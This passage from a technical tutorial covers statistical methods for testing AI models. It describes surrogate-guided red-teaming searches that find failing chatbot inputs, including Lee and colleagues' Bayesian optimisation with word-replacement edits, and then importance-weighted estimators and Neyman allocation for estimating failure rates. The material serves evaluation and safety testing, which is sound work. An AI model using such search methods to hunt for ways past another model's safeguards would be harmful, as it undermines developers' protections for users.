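| Learn the surrogate's parameters | BALD | Tests go to inputs that users never send |
| Predict outcomes on individual requests in use | EPIG | It needs a sample from P, and greedy batches have no guarantee |
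| Estimate the overall failure rate | Reduction in the variance of F | Gaussian beliefs fit rare failures badly |
| Estimate average loss when failures differ in severity | XWED | It can give high scores to labels that would not change the loss |
| Find where failures begin | Information gain about whether f(x*) is above τ | The failing region may have more than one part |
| Find out whether the surrogate is wrong | Expected discriminatory information | It needs a rival model for comparison |

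## Searching for failures with a surrogate model

To use these criteria, a tester needs candidate inputs to rank and a surrogate to score them. The search then runs as a loop:

1. Assemble a pool of candidate inputs, or have a language model write new ones.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results so far.
3. Score the candidates with an acquisition function.
4. Run the tested model on the best candidate, or on a batch of good ones, and judge the outputs.
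5. Add the results to the data and go back to step 2.

The loop saves effort because scoring a million candidates with a surrogate can take less work than running the tested model on a few thousand and judging its outputs.

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied an early version of this loop to chatbots and image generators. For the chatbots, candidates came from pools of 63,000 to a million user messages, some from dialogue datasets and some written by language models. The surrogate was a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. Its inputs were text embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, so each result mainly changes the predictions for similar messages.

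Their acquisition function was expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat a reference value. Bayesian optimisation normally uses the best score so far as the reference, because it looks for a single maximum. A red team wants many failures, so Lee and colleagues capped the reference at the score where a failure begins. Any candidate likely to exceed that score then counts as an improvement, even if the tester has already found a worse failure.

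A fixed pool is easy to search, and the tester knows where its inputs came from, but the search can only find failures that are already in the pool. Lee and colleagues' second version therefore also edited messages by replacing words, using one Gaussian process to pick the message and another to pick the edit. With a limit of 20,000 queries to the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, it found more than three times as many failures as the baselines.

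Testing one input at a time lets each result guide the next choice, but it is slow. The time to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of results. Lee and colleagues therefore tested in batches and fitted the surrogate to a spread-out subset of the results.

### A prior learned from other models

Lee and colleagues had to use random messages for their first queries, because their surrogate started with no results. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, avoids this by using previously tested models' results on the same questions. The prior mean for a question is the share of those models that failed it. The prior covariance of two questions is the sample covariance of their scores across those models, where a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0.

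Suppose ten past models answered questions A and B, and four failed A, four failed B and three failed both. Each question has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.267, and their covariance is 0.156. If a new model fails A, and the scores contain no noise, the prediction for B becomes

0.4 + (0.156 / 0.267) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.75

This is also the share of models that failed B among those that failed A. If the new model passes A, the prediction for B drops to 0.17.

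To estimate the failure rate on a benchmark of M questions, ProEval averages the predictions μ_t(x) over all of them after t tests. The variance of this average is

V_t = (1/M²) Σ_j Σ_j' k_t(x_j, x_j')

where k_t is the covariance that remains after t tests. The next test is the question that lowers V_t the most, which is the criterion for the average failure rate from the previous section. The reduction does not depend on the answers, so a tester can list all the questions in advance and run them in parallel.

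To find failures, ProEval first keeps the candidates that satisfy

μ + βσ ≥ λ

where μ is the predicted score, σ its standard deviation and λ the score that counts as a failure. The tester sets β to decide how much to favour uncertain inputs. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a question with μ = 0.3 qualifies if σ is 0.3 but not if σ is 0.1. Among the candidates that qualify, ProEval tests the one with the largest variance, so it looks for failures where it also has most to learn.

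ProEval can also write new questions. A language model receives several high-scoring questions as examples and writes a harder one in the same style. The model tends to copy the subject of the examples too, so examples about counting apples lead to more questions about counting apples. The topic-first version picks a topic before the model writes, favouring topics that have produced many failures or that it has rarely tried. It then asks the model for a question on that topic that uses the examples' reasoning pattern.

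### How much the prior contributes

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval with 16 models on nine benchmarks of reasoning, legal knowledge and safety judgements. They compared it with random sampling and four active-testing methods, which use a simpler surrogate to pick tests and reweight the results. The table shows each method's average error over the nine benchmarks for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when it was tested on only 1% of the questions.

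| How the tester picks questions | How the tester computes the estimate | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Share of tests that fail | 6.7 |
| By a simpler surrogate (four methods) | Reweighted results | 7.1 to 8.1 |
| At random | Gaussian process on other models' scores | 2.7 |
| By variance reduction | Gaussian process on other models' scores | 1.5 |
| By variance reduction | Gaussian process on tuned text embeddings | 7.3 |
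| By variance reduction | Gaussian process on untuned text embeddings | 10.6 |

More than three quarters of ProEval's improvement over random sampling comes from the prior, and the rest comes from its choice of questions. Without other models' scores on the same questions, ProEval did no better on average than random sampling. A company testing a new kind of misuse would lack these scores, because no other model has been tested on its inputs.

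In the paper's main result, ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer tests than the baselines to come within one percentage point of the true rate, and often needs only one or two tests. This comparison covers one model on four benchmarks. The count stops when the error first falls to one point, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when that happens, and the estimate may move away again. With 1% of the questions tested, the best version of ProEval was still off by 1.3 to 1.6 points on three of the four benchmarks. One point is also a loose standard for rare failures. The support assistant fails on 0.28% of requests, so guessing zero without running any tests would be accurate to within one point.

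The gains in finding failures do not depend on other models' scores in the same way. With text embeddings and a fixed pool, the failing-region rule found failures in 48% of its tests on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no reasoning questions, compared with 17% for random draws. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figures were 30% and 7%. Evidently, an embedding can still rank questions by difficulty when it is too crude to estimate an average.

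Huang and colleagues report an overall gain of about two to five times. The gain varied more for newly written questions. The topic-first version with untuned embeddings found failures in 31% of maths questions, compared with 7% for unguided writing, but in only 26% of yes/no questions, compared with 30%. The 30% baseline looks unusually high, since Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, failed only 20.5% of unguided yes/no questions. Against GPT-5, the topic-first version with tuned embeddings found failures in 19% of yes/no questions, compared with 5% for unguided writing.

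### What the guarantee covers

*ProEval* proves that its estimator, when built on other models' scores, is unbiased and has bounded error relative to the estimate the same tests would give if the tester knew the true prior. The proof assumes that the tested model's scores come from the same Gaussian process as the past models' scores. "Unbiased" here means that learning the prior from a sample of past models does not push the estimate up or down on average. The estimate may still be wrong on average for a model unlike the earlier ones.

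For N past models, M questions and t tests, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the two estimates differ by at most

√(κ + σ²) · √( 4M · [t + 1 + 2√(t·L) + 2L − 2/N] / ((N − t − 2) · δ) ), with L = ln(4M/δ)

Here κ is an upper limit on the prior variance of any question, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The factor M appears because the proof requires the predictions for all questions to be accurate at once. Huang and colleagues note that the bound is informative only if the number of past models grows faster than the number of questions. They suggest that a developer could meet this condition by counting the many checkpoints saved during training as past models.

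The bound is useful only with far more past models than questions. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so a 1% budget allows 13 tests. If κ + σ² is 0.25, the variance of a question that half the models fail, then at 95% confidence the bound drops below 1 only when N reaches about 1.6 million. Failure rates lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. The experiments had at most 15 past models, which makes N − t − 2 at most zero, so the formula gives no bound. Checkpoints from one training run share most of their failures, so they are a poor substitute for independent models.

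Computing a bound from the test results alone, without the prior, requires knowing each input's probability of being selected for testing, because the correction for selection divides by that probability. ProEval always takes the top-scoring question, so most questions had no chance of selection and the correction is impossible. Drawing questions at random and using the prior only for the estimate would allow both the estimate and the prior-free bound, but in the table above random selection lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average. The bound would still be weak with so few tests, since 13 random tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 21%.

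### A surrogate that is confident and wrong

When ProEval relied on other models' scores, its largest errors were on Gemma 3 12B's GSM8K results. The standard version's estimate was off by 29.8 percentage points, while random sampling was off by 6.3 on average.

The way ProEval builds its prior probably explains this. If every past model passed a question, its prior mean, its variance and its covariance with every other question are all zero, so no result on another question can change its prediction. Neither selection rule will pick it, because testing it would not reduce V_t and its μ + βσ is zero. A weak model can therefore fail hundreds of questions that the stronger past models all passed, and the estimate will not change. With untuned text embeddings, which do not force these variances to zero, the error for the same model and benchmark was only 1.4 points.

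A covariance estimated from 15 models can represent at most 14 independent patterns of failure across the 1,319 questions. These do not include a failure pattern that no earlier model showed, which a safety tester would particularly want to find.

Huang and colleagues try to avoid such errors by comparing the tested model with past ones on other benchmarks. ProEval groups models with similar results and gives no estimate if the tested model's group contains fewer than three past models. Excluding the 17 of 78 runs that fell below this minimum lowered the average error from 3.9 points to 2.7. But using every past model without grouping gave an average error of 2.8 points over all 78 runs. The exclusions mostly removed cases in which grouping had left too little data. Grouping also requires the tested model's results on other benchmarks, and the 1% budget doesn't include the evaluations needed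 to get them.

### Near-duplicate failures

Updating a surrogate on a failure raises its predictions of failure for similar inputs, so the next tests tend to be close to that failure. A search can therefore find a hundred failures that developers would fix with one change.

Lee and colleagues subtract a penalty for Self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a text shares with the failures already found. They also choose each batch with a determinantal point process, which favours batches whose similarity matrix has a large determinant. For two inputs with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.99 when s is 0.1, 0.19 when s is 0.9, and zero when the inputs are identical.

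These methods compare the wording or meaning of inputs, but two very different texts can trigger the same fault. In ProEval's topic-first writing, for example, the writer is instructed to copy the reasoning pattern of known failures into each new topic. The resulting failures on yes/no questions were spread almost evenly over topics, with 99% of the maximum entropy, but they could still come from a single fault.

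Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, group failures by how the model went wrong. ProbeLLM starts from benchmark questions and grows two search trees, in which each node is a tested question and its children are new questions based on it. One tree moves to subjects that earlier tests have not covered, and the other makes small changes to a question to see whether the failure recurs. There is no fitted surrogate. The search predicts from the failure rate among each node's descendants, and picks the child v of node u with the highest value of

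failure rate of v + β · √(ln N(u) / N(v))

where N counts the tests run below a node. Suppose u has 12 tests below it, and β is 1. A child with 6 failures in 10 tests scores 1.10, and a child with no failures in 2 tests scores 1.11, so the search gives the less explored child another try.

After the search, a language model describes each error, and a clustering program groups the failures using both the question and the error description. A language model then summarises each cluster from its typical failures and, to identify where the weakness stops, from pairs of similar questions where the tested model failed one and passed the other.

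Across five starting benchmarks, the 12 tested models failed 31% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions. Llama 3.1 8B failed 71% to 90% of them, compared with 38% to 67% of AutoDetect's questions and 35% to 46% of PAIR's, two earlier automated methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on ProbeLLM's questions formed 11 clusters, while its failures on existing benchmarks formed only two. But 32% to 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found fitted no cluster, depending on the model, so a developer would have to examine many of them one by one. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86. Huang, Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that weaker models fail in more ways, but a clustering program may find more groups simply because it has more failures to sort.

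### Testing where two versions disagree

A developer who has fine-tuned a model can use the original to help predict where the new one will fail. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) do this in *MetaSel* for image classifiers adapted to a new kind of data, such as noisy or low-contrast pictures. They expect more errors where the two versions disagree, because fine-tuning has moved the boundary between classes there.

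MetaSel is a small neural network that predicts whether the fine-tuned classifier will mislabel an image. Its inputs are both classifiers' raw scores for each class, the differences between those scores, whether their labels match, and how unusual the image is for each classifier. It learns from the labelled images used for fine-tuning and from similar images in the original test set. The tester then labels the images with the highest predicted chance of error.

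The study compared MetaSel with ten other selection methods on 68 fine-tuned classifiers, using budgets of 1% to 10% of the test images. At the middle level of image corruption, MetaSel matched or beat the best of the ten in all 92 comparisons. The reported average gains of 28% to 56% over the three strongest competitors are shares of the gap between the competitor's result and the maximum possible. If a budget of 100 images could contain 100 errors and a competitor found 80, a 30% gain would mean that MetaSel found 86.

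MetaSel has no rule to keep its selections diverse, and the study left out diversity-based methods because they were too slow. Its approach probably also needs care with language models, because developers often fine-tune them to change their answers. Disagreement between the versions would then mark many successful corrections along with the new failures.

A tester who can see only a model's outputs can train a second model to imitate it and use the imitation to choose tests. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) train a copy of a classifier this way, then make many slightly altered versions of the copy. They first test the inputs on which the most altered versions give a different answer from the copy. They expect these inputs to lie close to a decision boundary of the real classifier. The ranking depends on how well the copy imitates the classifier, so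 they check how often the two agree on separate inputs.

### Failures that come from the scorer

The surrogate learns from the scorer's labels, so the search targets scoring errors as well as real failures. Suppose a scorer catches every real failure of the support assistant but also flags 1% of its good replies. In a random sample of requests, about 78% of the flagged replies would be false alarms. If the false alarms share a recognisable feature, the surrogate will learn to predict them and the search will collect more of them.

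In Lee and colleagues' chatbot experiments, a classifier scored the user's message and the reply together, so an offensive message may have raised the score even when the reply was harmless. Scoring the reply alone would avoid this but would miss replies that are harmful only in context, such as agreement with an offensive message.

Newly written questions add another source of error because their reference answers can be wrong. In ProEval, the same language model writes each question and its answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues checked 80 such questions by hand and found that 90% of the answers were correct. On five of the eight questions with wrong answers, the tested model gave the same wrong answer, so the scorer missed a failure. They conclude that the reported failure rates are lower bounds on the true ones, but eight questions are limited evidence for this.

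The paper's own examples suggest errors in the other direction. It prints five maths problems as failures that ProEval found, but three of them have no valid answer, so a model's failure on those three is no evidence about its arithmetic. In one, a contestant answers 15 questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would take 11.25 right answers. In another, the clues about a person's age contradict each other. The third asks how much of a rug four square panels leave uncovered but doesn't give the panels' size.

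ProbeLLM reduces such errors by using only questions with checkable answers and by letting the model that writes them run code and search the web. But in the main experiments GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so one misunderstanding could affect both steps. Huang, Jiang and colleagues report that human reviewers found the questions and judgements reliable. The safest practice is to have someone who did not write the tests check each reported failure before it is listed.

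### What a list of failures proves

Each confirmed failure proves that the tested version can fail on that input, so f(x) is above zero there. If several differently worded inputs fail in the same way, developers also have evidence of a general weakness to repair. A list of such failures does not show how often users will meet them, just as the 10% failure rate on obfuscated requests is not the support assistant's failure rate in use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 68% of the questions that ProbeLLM developed from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, but that figure measures how well the search found failures, not how often the model fails on MMLU.

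A tester who knows how common each failing input is can get a lower bound on the failure rate by adding up P(x) · f(x) over those inputs. Suppose a search finds 40 inputs on which the support assistant always fails, and users send each of them once in a million requests. The lower bound is then 0.004%, while the true rate is 0.28%, 70 times as high.

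## Estimating the failure rate from selected tests

To estimate the failure rate in use from a surrogate-guided search, a tester has to weight each result, which requires knowing how often its input occurs in use and how likely the search was to select it. Suppose for now that the tester knows P exactly, so selection is the only reason the tests differ from use.

### Selection bias

If the tester draws inputs from Q, the expected share of failures is Σ Q(x) · f(x), while the failure rate in use is Σ P(x) · f(x). The difference is the selection bias:

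bias = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · f(x)

The bias is positive when the tester selects failing inputs more often than users send them, as a search is designed to do. Running more tests does not reduce the bias, because the raw share of failures converges to the failure rate under Q.

Suppose 5% of a search's tests are ordinary requests to the support assistant, 5% are long conversations and 90% are obfuscated requests. The expected number of failures in 1,000 tests is 0.05 + 0.5 + 90 = 90.55, compared with 2.8 if the tests were drawn at random. The raw failure rate is then 9.1%, or 32 times the true rate of 0.28%.

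Researchers who select training data in this way usually ignore the bias. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that only two of 15 highly cited papers on selecting images to train neural networks mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. In training, ignoring it can do little harm or even help. A model fits its own training data better than new data, which makes its training error too low, but a training set full of hard examples raises that error, so the two biases partly cancel. Testing involves no overfitting to offset the selection bias, so the tester should correct it.

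### Importance weights

The importance weight of an input is w(x) = P(x) / Q(x). If yᵢ is 1 when test i fails and 0 when it passes, the weighted estimate from n tests is

F̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · yᵢ

To see why this is unbiased, take a single test. It selects input x with probability Q(x), the model fails with probability f(x), and a failure contributes w(x). The expected contribution is therefore

Σ Q(x) · f(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) · f(x) = F

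and the average of n such contributions has the same expectation. In the search above, a failure on an ordinary request has a weight of 0.90/0.05 = 18, one in a long conversation has a weight of 1.8, and one on an obfuscated request has a weight of 0.011. The expected estimate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.10% = 0.28%.

Q(x) cancels only if it is above zero. If the search can never select certain inputs, the expected estimate falls short of F by exactly the failures those inputs cause in use. A tester who skips ordinary requests because they look safe will get 0.19% on average, however many tests they run. ProEval's top-score rule has this problem, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to adapt such rules. The tester can give inputs with higher scores a higher probability of selection, or can follow the rule most of the time and otherwise pick an input uniformly at random.

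The probabilities may change as results come in. Whatever the earlier results, the expected contribution of the next test is still F, as long as its weight uses the probability the input had when the tester drew it. The tester therefore has to record that probability at every step, because recomputing it later from an updated surrogate would give the wrong weights.

### Selecting from a pool without replacement

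A company rarely has a formula for P, but it may have a pool of N requests logged at random from use, each with a target probability of 1/N. If each request has one fixed result, testing it again adds no information, so the tester removes it from the pool after one test. A removed request cannot be selected in later draws. Farquhar and colleagues point out that weighting each result by 1/(N·q) then gives a biased estimate, which may not approach the true failure rate even as the number of tests grows.

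Their correction starts by making a separate estimate at every step. Let ℓ(i) be 1 if request i fails and 0 if it passes, let i_m be the request chosen for test m, and let q_m be the probability with which the tester chose it from those remaining. The estimate at step m is

a_m = ℓ(i_m) / (N · q_m) + (1/N) Σ (over t < m) ℓ(i_t)

The first term estimates what the untested requests add to the pool's failure rate. Its expected value is the number of failures among the untested requests divided by N, because q_m cancels as before. The second term adds the failures already found. The expected value of their sum is the pool's failure rate, so every a_m is unbiased.

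A plain average of these estimates counts early results too heavily, since each one reappears in the second term of every later step. With five random draws from a pool of ten, the weights would fall from 1.4 for the first test to 0.6 for the fifth, although all five deserve the same weight. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) averages the a_m with fixed constants that remove this imbalance. After M tests it gives

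F̂ = (1/M) Σ v_m · ℓ(i_m), with v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1]

The weight v_m has these parts:

- The leading 1 is the weight each result would have in a raw average.
- N − m + 1 is the number of requests left before test m, so 1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) compares the chance of selection under a random draw with the actual chance. It is below 1 for a request the search favoured and above 1 for one it neglected.
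- Subtracting 1 leaves the correction, which is zero if the draw was random.
- (N − M)/(N − m) scales the correction. It is smaller for early tests, whose results also enter later steps as known failures, and it is zero if the tester tests the whole pool.

Suppose a pool has four requests and only request A fails, so the pool's failure rate is 25%. The tester runs two tests. The first draw picks A with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, and the second draw keeps the same proportions among the three that remain. If A comes first, its weight is 0.571 and the estimate is 28.6%. If A comes second, which happens 23.3% of the time, its weight is 0.429 and the estimate is 21.4%. In the remaining 6.7% of cases, the tester misses A and the estimate is zero. The estimates average 0.7 × 28.6% + 0.233 × 21.4% = 25%, which matches the pool's failure rate, while the raw share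 of failures would average 46.7%.

LURE estimates the failure rate of the pool, which differs by chance from the rate in use. If the support assistant's pool holds 10,000 requests, its failure rate has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points around 0.28%, and no choice of tests within the pool can reduce that error.

### The variance of a failure search

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many campaigns, but a company runs one. How far that one is likely to be from the truth depends on the variance. If the tester runs n_g tests in group g, which has a share P_g of use and a failure rate f_g, the weighted estimate has variance

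Var(F̂) = Σ P_g² · f_g(1 − f_g) / n_g

The table applies this to 1,000 tests of the support assistant, first for the failure search and then for an allocation that minimises the variance. Variances are in millionths.

| Input group | Tests in the failure search | Variance from the group | Tests in the best allocation | Variance from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 50 | 16.184 | 704 | 1.149 |
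| Long conversations | 50 | 1.604 | 222 | 0.362 |
| Obfuscated requests | 900 | 0.010 | 74 | 0.121 |
| Total | 1,000 | 17.798 | 1,000 | 1.632 |

For 1,000 random draws, the variance is 0.0028 × 0.9972 / 1,000, or 2.792 × 10⁻⁶. The search finds 32 times as many failures as random testing, but its estimate has 6.4 times the variance, making it as precise as an estimate from 157 random tests. Nearly all of the variance comes from ordinary requests, which make up 90% of use but get only 50 tests. The 900 tests of obfuscated requests measure that group's failure rate very accurately, but the group is only 1% of use.

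### Neyman allocation

The best allocation gives each group a number of tests proportional to its share of use times the standard deviation of its results:

n_g ∝ P_g · σ_g, with σ_g = √(f_g(1 − f_g))

This rule is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, for Neyman (1934), *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no division of n tests can bring the variance below (Σ P_g σ_g)² / n, and this division reaches that value. For the support assistant, the products P_g σ_g are 0.9 × 0.0316 = 0.0284, 0.09 × 0.0995 = 0.0090 and 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0030, which add up to 0.0404. The groups therefore get about 70%, 22% and 7% of the tests. The variance is 1.7 times lower than for random draws, but the tests find only about 10 failures per 1,000.

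The tester has to guess the standard deviations before testing or estimate them from a pilot run. The rule still helps if these values are moderately wrong. If the tester underestimates the failure rate of ordinary requests by a factor of 10, the variance is still 24% lower than with random draws, but if the tester underestimates it by a factor of 100, the variance is 57% higher.

A tester who wants to find failures and also estimate the failure rate well can draw some tests at random from P and choose the rest by searching for failures. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) recommends such a mixture for importance sampling in general, because including the target distribution limits the weights.

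| Design | Ordinary, long and obfuscated | Failures per 1,000 tests | Largest weight | Variance relative to random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from P | 90%, 9%, 1% | 2.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure search | 5%, 5%, 90% | 91 | 18 | 6.4 |
| One fifth from P, the rest from the search | 22%, 5.8%, 72.2% | 73 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Half from P, half from the search | 47.5%, 7%, 45.5% | 47 | 1.9 | 1.03 |
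| Neyman allocation | 70.4%, 22.2%, 7.4% | 10 | 1.3 | 0.58 |

The even mixture seems to be the best compromise here. It finds half as many failures as the search does and estimates the failure rate almost as precisely as random testing.

### Selecting by expected loss

In a pool, the tester can give every input its own selection probability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if these probabilities are proportional to the true losses, LURE returns the pool's average loss exactly, even after one test. If 28 requests in a pool of 10,000 fail, the tester would draw only from those 28, each with probability 1/28, and the first weight would be 28/10,000, which is the failure rate. But to set these probabilities, the tester would already need to know the true losses, and therefore the failure rate.

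Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, replaced the true loss with the loss a surrogate expects. They tested image classifiers, using groups of 5 to 15 similar networks as surrogates. To estimate the loss as accurately as random testing, their method needed about a quarter as many labels on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects in ten classes), and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

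The choice of surrogate mattered greatly. When the tested classifier was its own surrogate, the method chose inputs where the classifier was unsure. For a standard network trained on 250 clothing images, this did worse than random testing. Some of the largest losses come from confident mistakes, which a model's own uncertainty does not reveal. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate in that experiment, probably because its mistakes differed from the network's.

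A criterion that is good for learning about a model can be poor for estimating how often it fails. Kossen and colleagues also tried selecting tests by mutual information, the BALD criterion, and it did worse than the model's predictive entropy. Mutual information excludes uncertainty that no further data can remove, but inputs with random outcomes still add to the average loss. For example, a tester using mutual information would hardly ever select the coin-flip prompt, even though it fails half the time and would account for a large part of the failure rate if users sent it often.

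When results are only pass or fail, expected loss divides the tests in proportion to P_g · f_g, which gives shares of 32%, 32% and 36% for the support assistant. The variance is then F(1 − F)/n, the same as for random draws, so this allocation makes the estimate no more precise. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the root-mean-square loss instead. For a pass/fail test, this is the square root of the predicted chance of failure, and it leads to almost the same shares as Neyman allocation.

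### Experiments on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every result takes too much computation when the surrogate is a language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, avoided this by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then leaving it unchanged. They estimated the average loss of Llama 2 models on four tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and detecting hate speech. Compared with random testing, LURE usually lowered the squared error by 25% to 50%, with a median of 32%. Squared error under random testing is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so random testing would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match the median reduction. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a tested model with 70 billion. Estimating the loss directly from the surrogate's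 predictions, as in the work that introduced XWED, was usually much less accurate because the surrogate's errors directly affected the estimate.

The method failed when the 70-billion-parameter model served as its own surrogate on the film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels. They found that 67% of the 136 reviews with the highest loss were mislabeled, and removing all 136 fixed the problem. The failure probably occurred because the surrogate predicted these reviews' labels with high confidence and gave them little chance of selection, so each mislabeled review that was selected had both a large loss and a large weight. False alarms could distort the support assistant's estimated failure rate in the same way. With 1,000 tests, a single false alarm on an ordinary request would raise the estimate by 1.8 percentage points, more than six times the true failure rate.

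Results conflict on whether LURE helps when the tested model writes out its answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two versions of LURE did no better than random testing on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the individual weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model. But Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Testing*, turned each question in three sets of science and medical questions into a statement to judge true or false. Using LURE on these statements cut the error by about 40%.

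The selection scores may explain the difference. In the second study, too, selecting by the model's raw entropy did badly, with nearly twice the error of random testing. The best score was the cross-entropy between an even split and the model's probabilities. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues say this score gives less weight to confident answers, but their formula does the reverse, giving 1 bit when the model is undecided and 3.3 bits when it is 99% sure. Raw entropy is close to zero for a confident answer, so the question has a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight in the estimate if it is selected. The cross-entropy never falls below 1 bit, so no question has such a tiny chance of selection.

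Liu and colleagues instead drop individual weights and approximate Neyman allocation:

1. A smaller surrogate model answers each question ten times.
2. The tester computes the entropy of the answers after merging those with the same meaning.
3. Questions with zero entropy form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size in order of entropy.
4. Each group gets labels in proportion to N_h · (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75), where N_h is the number of questions in it and p_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.
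5. The tester draws questions at random within each group, and weights the group averages by group size.

The last step makes the estimate unbiased no matter how poor the surrogate is, because every question in a group has the same chance of selection. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random testing to reach the same accuracy, or 22.9% fewer on average. When GPT-5.4 Nano was the surrogate for GPT-5.4 on graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave an estimate as accurate as 30 labels from random testing.

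For one pair of models, approximate Neyman allocation had a squared error that averaged 83.7% of random testing's. Allocating labels in proportion to group size alone averaged 91.4%, and true Neyman allocation, which uses the tested model's standard deviations, averaged 82.8%. At 100 labels, the approximation had a lower error than the true rule (80.7% versus 85.7%), probably because of noise in the simulation.

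The square root cannot exceed 0.5, so the constant 0.75 keeps any group from getting more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. This limit protects against a misleading surrogate but loses much of the possible gain when failures are rare. With the support assistant's true standard deviations, the formula would reduce the estimate's variance to 87% of its value under random draws, compared with 58% for pure Neyman allocation. Errors in all of these experiments were also far more common than the support assistant's failures, so the reported savings may not carry over.

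### Using cheap predictions without trusting them

Predictions can also lower the variance after selection. Suppose an automated judge scores the model's replies to every request in the pool, while human reviewers score only the selected ones. Let j(i) be the judge's score for request i and J its average over the pool. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues replace each human score ℓ(i) in LURE with

ℓ(i) − λ · (j(i) − J)

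Over the whole pool, j(i) − J averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is bad. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction subtracted from it. In the paper's experiments, which used a general-purpose predictor instead of a judge, the method was usually more accurate than both LURE and random testing. Plain LURE did worse than random testing on two image datasets, probably because its surrogate predicted the losses badly.

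Rare failures make this harder. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the support assistant's failures and has no false alarms. With random draws, using the judge can cut the variance by about 80%. If the judge also flags 1% of good replies, most of its flags are false alarms and the best possible cut is 14%. Giving the judge full weight (λ = 1) would raise the variance to 3.7 times that of random draws without the judge.

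### Why an unbiased estimate is not a bound

A PAC bound has to hold in all but a fraction δ of campaigns, while an unbiased estimate can be too low in most of them. In 58% of campaigns that use the 5%, 5% and 90% design with 1,000 tests, no ordinary request or long conversation fails. The estimate then comes from obfuscated requests alone and is close to 0.10%, about a third of the true rate. Higher estimates in the other campaigns bring the average up to the true rate, because each failure in a long conversation adds 0.18 percentage points and each failure on an ordinary request adds 1.8.

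Estimating the variance from the same results does not solve the problem. In those 58% of campaigns, the spread of the weighted results gives a 95% interval of about 0.08% to 0.12%. The 95% interval would therefore miss the true rate in more than half of campaigns.

Berrada and colleagues estimate LURE's error by a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the weighted results and measures how much their average varies. Their nominal 95% intervals for the estimate's squared error, not for the model's loss, contained the true value 88% of the time. The method has no theoretical guarantee because the resampling ignores how each selection depends on earlier ones. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LURE's errors approach a normal distribution as the pool and the number of tests grow together. This justifies the usual confidence intervals for large campaigns, but the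 paper leaves guarantees for a fixed number of tests to future work.

The estimate is unbiased if every request has a positive chance of selection, but it can still be too variable to be useful. Suppose the search sends only 0.01% of its tests to ordinary requests, so that each failure there has a weight of 9,000. In a campaign of 1,000 tests, such a failure turns up about once in 10,000 campaigns, and it then adds 900 percentage points to the estimate. The other 9,999 campaigns find no failures on ordinary requests. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

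The tester can prevent this with a minimum selection probability. If every input's chance of selection is at least P(x)/B, no weight exceeds the cap B. A failure's squared contribution w² is then at most B · w, and since the expected value of w · y is F,

Var(F̂) ≤ F(B − F) / n

For rare failures, this limit is about B times the variance of random testing. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove a similar limit for LURE when every remaining request has a selection probability of at least β/N. Farquhar and colleagues assume the same condition to prove that LURE approaches the true rate as tests accumulate. Kossen and colleagues set the minimum selection probability at 0.2 times the probability under a random draw, which caps the weights at about 5.

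A tester can guarantee a cap of B by drawing a fraction 1/B of the tests from P. The cap also limits how much any one result can change the estimate, as required by the inequalities used to derive a finite-sample bound.

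## Bounds that hold under adaptive selection and early stopping

The formulas that give 299 tests with no failures, or 473 with one, assume that the tester fixed a plan in advance and followed it. In real campaigns, testers adapt to the results in three ways, each of which violates a different assumption.

| What depends on earlier results | Assumption it breaks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The next input | The tests are independent draws from P | Importance weights with known selection probabilities |
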